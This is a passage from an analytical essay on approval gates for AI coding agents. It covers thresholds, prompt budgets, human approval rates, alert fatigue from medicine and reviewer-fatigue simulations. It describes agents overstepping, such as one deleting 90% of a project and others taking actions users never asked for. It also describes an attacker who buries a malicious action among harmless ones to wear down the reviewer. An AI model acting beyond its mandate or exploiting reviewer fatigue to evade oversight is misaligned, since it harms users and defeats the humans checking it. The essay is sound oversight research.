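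The split gate also stops 56% of harmless irreversible actions. That rate is high, but the class is small, so the gate raises only 56 prompts there. It raises another 14 among the 891 harmless recoverable actions.

### A fixed number of prompts

A developer may find it hard to quantify the burden of a prompt, but easier to decide how many they are willing to answer. The goal is then to prevent as much harm as possible within that limit.

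Suppose a gate has used all its prompts, and the least useful one in one class prevents less harm on average than one more prompt would in another class. Moving a prompt from the first class to the other prevents more harm for the same number of interruptions. The developer can keep making such moves until the last prompt in every class prevents the same expected harm, so that

*p*₁*L*₁ = *p*₂*L*₂ = … = λ,

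where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of harm at each class's cut-off. The exceptions are classes in which the gate already stops everything or in which no action is worth a prompt. The value λ is the harm that one more prompt would prevent, and it does the work of *c* in the earlier rule. A smaller budget means a higher λ and higher cut-offs in every class.

The split gate in the example produces about 75 prompts per 1,000 actions, useful ones included. A shared threshold has to be set at about 2.43 to produce the same number. At that threshold, a prompt prevents 0.23 units of harm on average among recoverable actions and 150 among irreversible ones. Almost all of the shared gate's prompts are still for recoverable actions, and it lets through about 692 units of harm, compared with 66 for the split gate.

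The budget version needs less information about how harmful mistakes are, because only the relative seriousness of the classes matters. If the developer has underestimated every kind of miss by the same factor, the best way to distribute the prompts does not change. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that offer help unasked, includes budgets of this kind for interruptions and questions, and caps the probability of severe loss.

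A limit on accumulated risk works less well. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their gate that added up the expected loss of the actions it had let run and, once the total reached a limit, sent further actions for checking. With the same amount of computation, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful failure rose from 7.0% to 11.8%. After reaching the limit, the gate used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task, when there was little harm left to prevent.

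### When nobody knows what a miss costs

The main objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows *L*. A developer can hardly say whether a leaked password is as bad as 100 needless prompts or 10,000, and the answer depends on the password. The value chosen for *L* can decide the policy. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treated the worst misses as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which led to escalating almost everything. Turan notes that a milder ratio would have led to a different policy.

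The table shows what happens in the worked example if the developer's estimate is ten times too high or too low. The costs use the true values, 10 for recoverable actions and 1,000 for irreversible ones.

| Class | Assumed cost of a miss | Threshold | Needless prompts | Harmful actions missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 1 | 4.30 | 0.4 | 90% | 82 |
| Recoverable | 10 (correct) | 3.15 | 14 | 56% | 64 |
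| Recoverable | 100 | 1.99 | 142 | 16% | 157 |
| Irreversible | 100 | 0.99 | 16 | 16% | 173 |
| Irreversible | 1,000 (correct) | −0.16 | 56 | 1.6% | 71 |
| Irreversible | 10,000 | −1.31 | 90 | 0.05% | 90 |

Each tenfold error moves the threshold by 1.15 points. The threshold moves less when harmful and harmless scores are further apart. In this example, a developer who is unsure should guess low for recoverable actions and high for irreversible ones, because each of those errors adds less than 20 to the total.

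The worst combination in the table, assuming 100 for both classes, has a total cost of 330. The best shared threshold has a total cost of 594, even though it uses the correct costs. The advantage of splitting comes entirely from correcting the one-point difference in scores. Without that difference, splitting with these wrong estimates would have gained nothing.

Putting the classes in the wrong order is a much worse mistake. If the developer swapped the two costs, the split gate would cost about 1,060, almost as much as having no gate (1,090). So the developer needs to know which class is more serious, and very roughly by how much. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they halved their gate's estimates of consequence. The share of tasks with serious failures rose from 7.0% to 18.8%, compared with 25.9% for a gate that ranked actions by probability alone under the same test.

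Another response is to estimate *L* from data. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) summarises work with B. Zadrozny on problems where the probability and cost of an error both vary from case to case and have to be learned. For agents, this would require a record of incidents and their costs.

#### Fixing the miss rate instead

The Neyman–Pearson approach does not require the developer to state *L*. Instead, the developer sets a maximum acceptable miss rate and picks the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms without exceeding it. This requires neither the base rate nor calibrated probabilities, and a test on known harmful actions can show whether the gate meets its target. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies this approach to gates for AI agents and proves that, for a single decision, no rule using the same information can produce fewer false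 alarms at the same miss rate.

Choosing a miss rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a needless prompt. In the worked example, a limit of 5% in each class puts the thresholds at 1.36 and 0.36, which a developer would choose if every miss were as bad as about 360 needless prompts. That is 36 times the true figure for recoverable actions and about a third of it for irreversible ones. The gate raises 358 needless prompts and has a total cost of 412, which is lower than with the best shared threshold but three times that of the split gate. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that equal detection rates across groups generally require different thresholds, so using the same miss rate for both classes already means splitting the threshold. To get the full benefit, the developer also has to choose a stricter limit for the more serious class.

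Verifying a strict limit takes many examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) calculates that, to be 95% confident that an error rate is below 5%, a standard method needs at least 59 examples of the class whose errors it limits. If 5% of harmful actions scored below the threshold, a sample of 59 would all score above it by chance only about 4.8% of the time. The same formula gives 299 examples for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, too few even for a 5% limit. In the worked example, where one action in 1,000 is both irreversible and harmful, collecting 59 natural examples would take about 59,000 actions. Developers can write test cases instead, but the guarantee then covers only real actions that resemble them.

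Ray's experiment shows the effect of too few examples. In it, 23 models scored 97 ordinary and 35 malicious task instructions from a test set for agents. Ray used half the examples at a time to set thresholds. With a target miss rate of 5%, the procedure set every model's threshold to block everything. With a target of 10%, one model missed only 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of ordinary ones. The instructions came without the context of a task, which probably made them harder to judge than real actions.

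Blocking every action would make an agent useless, but blocking every action in one small class may be acceptable, especially if the gate asks rather than refuses. Suppose the gate in the worked example ignored the score, asked about every irreversible action and let every recoverable one run. It would raise 99 needless prompts and miss all nine harmful recoverable actions, for a combined loss of 189. That is more than the 136 from the best separate thresholds but less than a third of the 594 from the best shared one. The developer would also not have to estimate any probabilities.

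## How do people respond to a stream of approval requests?

People often approve dangerous requests that researchers plant among ordinary ones. In everyday use they approve nearly everything, and many eventually arrange not to be asked. Most of the calculations so far assume instead that a person will refuse a harmful action when asked to approve it.

### Planting a dangerous command

For a controlled test reported in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, whereas Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

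The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If a person had checked everything the reviewer allowed with that level of care, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

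Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop could reflect differences between the testers who answered many prompts and those who answered few. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of what the testers missed, because they already approved 83% of dangerous commands near the start. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. They may have started the session with a habit of approving, or failed to recognise the danger.

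The testers worked in a test environment where their own files and projects were not at risk, so they had less reason to read closely. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made the automatic reviewer the default. It did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which would show whether their 143 refusals reflected judgment or a general reluctance to approve. Developers guarding their own work might well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to improve a great deal to match 89%.

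People have done better in other settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required actions and stopped 60% of those that went too far. Their refusals varied by action, with 27 of the 34 refusing to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 refusing an unrequested call to the airport.

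Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an unrequested action. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also harmless enough that a careful person might approve them.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make Yan's participants stricter. For another group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group stopped 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the result is better evidence about people's judgment than about how they respond over a long day of coding.

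*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes an online game in which players missed a third of the threats across 40,000 plays. Several prompts were ambiguous. For example, reading a shell configuration file exposes credentials only if the developer keeps them there. Some misses may therefore have been reasonable answers to prompts that lacked the necessary context.

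### What people approve in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports almost the same rate for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In a week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

Claude Code users are much more likely to reject a plan that the agent presents for approval. They reject 39% of plans, so they clearly do not approve everything they see. But the gap between 39% and 3% is a poor measure of inattention, because a plan is more likely to need changes than a command to run tests, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a revision.

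Amazon staff tried an automatic reviewer in Kiro, and like OpenAI's, it stopped few actions. It handled about 97% of the actions it reviewed without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. These were not the same actions that users had approved by hand.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most (77%) also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

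*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. Of these users, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%), which is how the password got out in the login example.

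Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not significantly less likely than the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve without close review than those who had not (70% versus 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

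These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. The survey did not record how many prompts each person received, so it cannot show that more prompts lead to less care. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check.

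There is less evidence about the resulting harm. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

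### Turning the gate off

Users who approve requests without reading them may still notice something odd, but many users turn off some or all of the prompts and lose that chance. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with the "trust all tools" setting on.

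Other users keep the approval prompts but write broad exceptions to them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had a similar rule for Python, and that one configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

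A rule like this splits the threshold by treating one class of actions differently. But if users write it to stop the interruptions, they are choosing the class by how often it interrupts them. Python commands are a likely choice because they are frequent and mostly harmless, even though they can do almost anything.

People may also switch off prompts for reasons other than fatigue. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of Claude Code use, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. They may be coming to trust it more. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be watching the work instead of approving each step.

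Removing the prompts has contributed to real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, though some described security flaws rather than losses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so these counts do not show how much riskier it is to work without prompts.

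A strict threshold can therefore leave users with less protection than a moderate one. In the two-class example, a shared threshold of 1 misses 16% of harmful irreversible actions and a threshold of 1.5 misses 31%, but the stricter setting produces many more needless prompts. Suppose the stricter gate is so irritating that a quarter of the agent's work takes place with the gate off, while everyone leaves the milder gate on. The share of harmful irreversible actions that get past the stricter gate is then

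0.25 + 0.75 × 16% ≈ 37%,

which is worse than the milder gate's 31%. The milder gate stays ahead as long as less than about 9% of the work takes place with it switched off.

The quarter is only an illustration, though it matches the share of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. To choose between the two thresholds, a developer would need to know how that share changes with the number of prompts, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon reports this. The calculation also assumes that people refuse every harmful action they are asked about, but Anthropic's experiment suggests they refuse far fewer.

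### Correct and careless overrides in medicine

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose. The doctor can override the alert and go ahead, much like a user approving an agent's prompt. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors and other staff overrode 46% to 96% of alerts.

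Medical researchers have done more than agent researchers to separate correct overrides from careless ones. Pharmacists or physicians typically check a sample of overrides against the patient's records and published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, 29% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble or the doctor planned to monitor the risk.

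*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Prescribers accepted 40% of them and overrode the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. If that share held for every override, about 41 of the 60 overrides per 100 alerts would be correct and about 19 wrong. Counting all 60 as errors would overstate the number of errors about threefold. The errors were still serious, because some put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Even if all 40 acceptances were correct, prescribers would have missed 19 of the 59 alerts they should have accepted, or about a third.

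The share of overrides that are correct depends heavily on the type of alert. In Poly and colleagues' review, it ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 27% to 88% for alerts about kidney function. It also varies between hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and that allergy overrides were among those most often judged inappropriate. Inpatient orders at these hospitals set off 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

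A developer could review agent approvals the same way, by sampling some from each action class and comparing what the user had asked for with what each action did. Users might approve project edits and uploads at similarly high rates, but the samples might show that almost all the edit approvals were correct and many of the upload approvals were mistakes.

### Overload or desensitisation?

Researchers disagree about why people stop paying attention to alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations. One is cognitive overload, in which people receive too much information, much of it useless, and lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it.

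Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. They concluded that the results fit overload from too many uninformative alerts combined with complex work.

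To test desensitisation, one study followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance started high and then fell. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This is weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped responding to alerts before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

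The evidence for overload has gaps too. Ancker and colleagues did not check which overrides were appropriate, and a clinician who receives more reminders may simply receive more useless ones. Clinicians who got more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, which would be surprising if overload were the cause. The researchers could learn little from responses to the drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

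The override rate can also fall without attention recovering. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%, without reading any alert more carefully.

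Clinicians' accounts contain both explanations. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some found alerts tiring because they took so much effort to interpret. Others no longer noticed them or dismissed them by habit, and one described becoming more careful for a while before "your brain kind of becomes complacent again". Several did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise and dismiss at a glance, though dismissing alerts that quickly could lead a doctor to miss an important one.

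Research on computer security warnings provides clearer evidence of desensitisation. Salerno and colleagues cite work on browser warnings and other security messages showing that people pay less attention after repeated exposure and that a warning's design affects how they respond. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and others, which found that varying a warning's appearance reduces desensitisation, also called habituation.

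For approval prompts, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If overload is the main problem, people should become more careful again when they get fewer prompts. For example, a developer who no longer has to approve the deletion of old build files should read the prompt about an upload more carefully. If desensitisation is the main problem, the effect of past prompts carries over into the next session. Sending fewer prompts would slow the decline in attention but do little for someone who has already answered thousands, and a prompt that looks different might work better.

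The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits either explanation, because the testers' workload and their exposure to prompts grew together. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by planting a dangerous command at the start of a second session, after a break. If people caught it as often as they did at the start of the first session, overload would be the better explanation.

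Needless prompts about recoverable actions can make people less careful with irreversible ones, through either overload or desensitisation. Overload has this effect whatever the prompts look like, but desensitisation has it only if the two kinds of prompt look alike, as they usually do when every action goes through the same approval box.

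## How does a tiring reviewer change the best threshold?

The earlier threshold calculations assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same however many prompts they answer. If accuracy falls as prompts pile up, lowering the threshold also makes the reviewer less accurate, because it sends them more prompts.

A harmful action can get past a gate and its reviewer in two ways. Either the gate lets it run without asking, or the gate asks and the reviewer approves it. If the gate's miss rate is *m*, and the reviewer refuses a share *r* of the harmful actions they are asked about, the share of harmful actions that run is

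*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − (1 − *m*)*r*.

If the gate misses 16% of harmful actions and the reviewer refuses 90% of the harmful actions it flags, about 24% of all harmful actions run. If the same reviewer refuses only half of those flagged, 58% run.

The share of harm prevented is (1 − *m*)*r*. Lowering the threshold always raises 1 − *m*, so if *r* is fixed, it always prevents more harm, and the only argument against it is the developer's time. But if the reviewer tires, every extra prompt also lowers *r*.

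### When more prompts prevent less harm

Suppose the gate already stops *K* harmful actions in a session, and each further prompt lowers the reviewer's refusal rate by *d*. Asking about one more action, with probability *p* of being harmful, prevents *pr* harmful actions on average. It also loses *Kd* of the refusals the reviewer would otherwise have made. The extra prompt prevents harm overall only if

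*p* > *Kd* / *r*.

This cut-off exists even if the developer's time is worth nothing. It rises as the reviewer tires faster. It also rises as the gate gets better at finding harmful actions, because an inattentive reviewer then has more of them to approve without checking.

The two-class example shows the effect when we add a hypothetical reviewer to its gate and use one threshold for all actions. The reviewer refuses 90% of harmful actions when prompts are very rare. This rate falls by 0.2 percentage points for each prompt per 1,000 actions, to a minimum of 10%.

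| Threshold | Prompts per 1,000 actions | Reviewer refuses | Harmful irreversible actions the gate stops | Harmful irreversible actions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 471 | 10% | 84% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 291 | 32% | 69% | 22% |
| 2 | 152 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 67 | 77% | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 25 | 85% | 16% | 13% |

A threshold of 1 gives the gate its lowest miss rate but prevents the least harm. Harm prevention is highest at a threshold of about 2 and falls on both sides.

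A tiring reviewer produces such a peak only if the refusal rate falls steeply enough. If it fell by only 0.01 points per prompt, a threshold of 1 would prevent 72% of harmful irreversible actions and a threshold of 2 only 44%, so the stricter threshold would still be better.

### Prompts in one class weaken protection in the others

All action classes draw on the same reviewer's attention. In the example, the split gate with thresholds of 3.15 and −0.16 produces about 75 prompts per 1,000 actions. One more needless prompt, say about a folder of old build files, lowers the refusal rate by 0.2 points across all classes. If a recoverable miss counts as 10 units of harm and an irreversible one as 1,000, as before, the lower refusal rate adds about 2.05 units of expected harm, of which 1.97 come from irreversible actions. Adding the 1 unit counted earlier for the developer's time brings the prompt's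 total harm to about 3 units.

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes this problem in economic terms. Every false alarm or unnecessary prompt leaves less attention for everything else that needs it, and whoever adds the prompt does not bear that loss. One remedy it discusses is a tax on the use of attention. In the example, the right tax on a prompt would be the 2.05 units.

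Including that penalty raises both thresholds, to about 3.9 for recoverable actions and 0.5 for irreversible ones. Prompts fall from 75 to 36, and the reviewer refuses 83% of the harmful actions it sees instead of 75%. The gate stops slightly fewer harmful irreversible actions (94% instead of 98%), but the gate and reviewer together prevent 78% instead of 74%. The tradeoff is that they prevent only 15% of harmful recoverable actions, down from 33%. Counting needless prompts and misses at the earlier penalties, the total loss is about 334, compared with 857 for the best shared threshold with the same reviewer.

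Several agents can also share one reviewer's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that activity multiplies with the number of agents, and that review can become reflexive long before any visible failure. If a developer supervised five agents through gates still set for one, the 36 prompts would become about 180 and the refusal rate would drop from 83% to 54%.

This argument assumes that prompts about one kind of action make people less careful with another. Experimental evidence supports this, at least when the prompts look alike. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures in a web browser. Some saw a security message after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, having dismissed 14 routine notifications about their score. When the message was a location request that closely resembled the notifications,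 about 25% of the early group clicked through, compared with 46% of the late group. For a similar-looking warning about installing a browser extension, the shares were 25% and 39%, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Click-through did not rise significantly for two messages that looked different, but few people clicked through them in either position, so the study could have missed a small effect. Vance and colleagues also showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People reacted to it about as quickly in the fifteenth position as in the first, which suggests that they had become used to the notifications rather than simply tired. But the task took only about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about a full day of approvals. If these results carry over to agents, counting prompts is too crude a measure of load, because prompts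 that resemble the dangerous one do more damage than others.

### Turan's simulation

Turan's June 2026 paper applies this reasoning to coding agents. It uses 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Most are deliberately hard, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test environment; 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as an encoded deletion command; and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, and Anthropic's Haiku language model scores the rest.

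Each decision has a price:

| Label | Gate lets it run | Gate asks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

Because of these penalties, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. Asking about all 125 actions gives a total penalty of 73. A gate that let all 42 safe actions run, but also let through just one action it should have blocked, would have a total penalty of 80.

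The score was much better than chance, but it was far too low for some dangerous actions. Averaged over every share of actions the gate could allow, 37% of the allowed actions were dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or blocking. A random score would give 66% with these labels, and a perfect one about 30%. To catch every dangerous action, the gate had to stop nearly all the safe ones, so at least one dangerous action must have scored about as low as the safest. Anthropic's larger model Sonnet reduced the average only to 35%, a difference Turan considers small enough to fall within the uncertainty of the labels.

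That uncertainty is large. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance, and labelled the same actions as each. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority view matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, since a model told to be cautious will flag more actions than one told to be pragmatic. Three human developers might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did. Still, a gate's measured miss rate depends on whose labels it is compared with.

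The reviewer in the simulation follows a simple formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. They catch everything up to that point, lose two percentage points with each further review, and never fall below 20%. With a capacity of 25, they reach that floor at the 65th review.

| Capacity (reviews) | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
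|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking the reviewer about every action let more danger through than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. The best share is still far above capacity, since with a capacity of 25 it means 80 reviews, the last 15 of them at the 20% floor. A tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer when an action is probably dangerous, as two-thirds of the actions in this set were.

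That proportion makes the 64% a poor guide for a real product, where harmful actions are far rarer and most prompts would be needless. "Danger let through" also covers more than harm, because 52 of the 83 dangerous actions needed only a person's approval. The simulation counts a careless approval of one of these as a failure even if a careful reviewer would have approved it too.

Turan says the shape of the result follows from the assumed curve. The simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan alone supplied the reference labels. The simulation adds to the formula by showing that, with a real model's scores on plausible commands, a steep enough decline makes full review worse than partial review.

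An attacker can exploit the same curve. Turan simulated one who hides a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100, and then its success rate rose to about 80%, the same maximum as at the higher setting. This comparison assumes that the gate stops the malicious action for review at either setting, but a milder gate would let some attacks run without a prompt.

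### Alarms and their operators as one system

Engineers studied this problem in cockpits, factories and power plants long before there were AI agents. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and the person who checks it as a single detection system. Designers usually set an alarm to best balance its own detections against its false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for alarm and person together, and that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could greatly improve their joint performance.

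Their model treats the reviewer and the gate as noisy channels that are partly correlated, which the product (1 − *m*)*r* leaves out. If both tend to miss the same harmful actions, the extra ones that a lower threshold sends to the reviewer are those the reviewer is least likely to refuse. Anthropic's testers, for example, did worst on the commands that the automatic reviewer also missed. With this overlap, lowering the threshold helps less than the formula suggests, and the best threshold is higher.

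Some people make fewer errors with more alarms. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) asked 47 people to correct texts with a simulated spell-checker at different thresholds. The better threshold depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On the easier passages, the more able participants made 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive setting. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so developers who choose their own threshold may not pick the best one.

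Gadala and colleagues also cite a 2001 mammography study by Zheng and others, in which more false prompts made readers miss more signs of cancer in areas the software had not marked. Needless approval prompts could similarly distract a developer from actions that run without asking for approval. The two-stage formula has no term for this effect.

Machine learning researchers came to this question through "learning to defer", which trains a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Two learning-to-defer methods deal with workload in different ways.

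*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that puts a hard limit on each reviewer's workload. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch to minimise the cost of errors within those limits. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average. Like the prompt budget discussed earlier, it assumes that an analyst's accuracy does not depend on workload up to the limit.

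*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, which models a person's accuracy as first improving as they warm up and then falling along an S-shaped curve. FALCON bases each decision on both the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled. It can therefore give the person a hard case early in a session and handle an equally hard one itself later, whereas a fixed threshold treats the two alike.

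FALCON's advantage was greater when experts tired faster. On a set of everyday photographs, its accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work, beat the best earlier method by 0.8 percentage points with a steady expert, 3.8 with a normally tiring one and 5.0 with one who tired rapidly. These experts were simulated, and every case tired them equally. In one test, the researchers modelled fatigue on real radiologists, whose detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again beat the other methods.

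### How fast do real reviewers tire?

Anthropic's experiment is the closest thing to a measured curve for agent approvals, and its rates are much lower than Turan's. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The lower level does not by itself change which threshold prevents the most harm. The share prevented is a product, so multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 reduces prevention by the same factor at every threshold. Turan's curve would end at 3.4% if scaled this way, not far from the testers' 5%, so the assumed decline is not obviously too steep in relative terms.

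The choice of threshold matters less with the scaled curve. With a capacity of 25, Turan's best setting catches 58% of danger and full review catches 43%. With the scaled curve, the figures are about 10% and 7%. At that level, asking a person isn't effective protection at any threshold, and a prompt prevents about a sixth of the harm it would with a flawless reviewer. Refusing serious actions or sending them to an automatic reviewer then becomes much more attractive than asking a person.

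The speed of the decline is far less certain. If the drop from 17% to 5% took about 50 prompts, each prompt reduced the testers' refusal rate by about 2.4% of its current value. The radiologists' detection rate fell by about 0.17% per reading. A threshold set for one group would therefore be badly wrong for the other. If a gate stops two harmful actions in a session, then by the condition given earlier, one more prompt is worthwhile with the testers only if it has at least about a 5% chance of concerning a harmful action. With the radiologists, a chance of about 0.3% is enough.

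It is also uncertain whether prompts caused the testers' decline, because the two percentages come from different people. If the number of prompts had no effect, the refusal rate would be low but constant, and asking about more actions would still prevent slightly more harm. With only two data points, we also can't tell whether the rate fell steadily or dropped suddenly after a certain number of prompts. A sudden drop would favour a hard limit like DeCCaF's.

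Turan calls for a study that fits the curve to real reviewers. To find the best threshold, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different numbers of prompts, plant known harmful actions at several points in each session, and record refusals of harmless actions. Varying the mix of prompts while keeping the total constant would show whether a needless prompt about a file deletion makes reviewers more likely to let an upload through.

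## Does ranking warnings by severity bring attention back?

Besides changing which prompts people see, a designer can rank them by severity, so that a serious one looks different from a routine one or is harder to dismiss. The closest real tests come from drug-interaction warnings, which some hospitals present alike and others sort into tiers by severity. Doctors comply more often where the warnings are tiered, but it is much harder to show that they pay more attention.

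### Two hospitals with the same interaction checker

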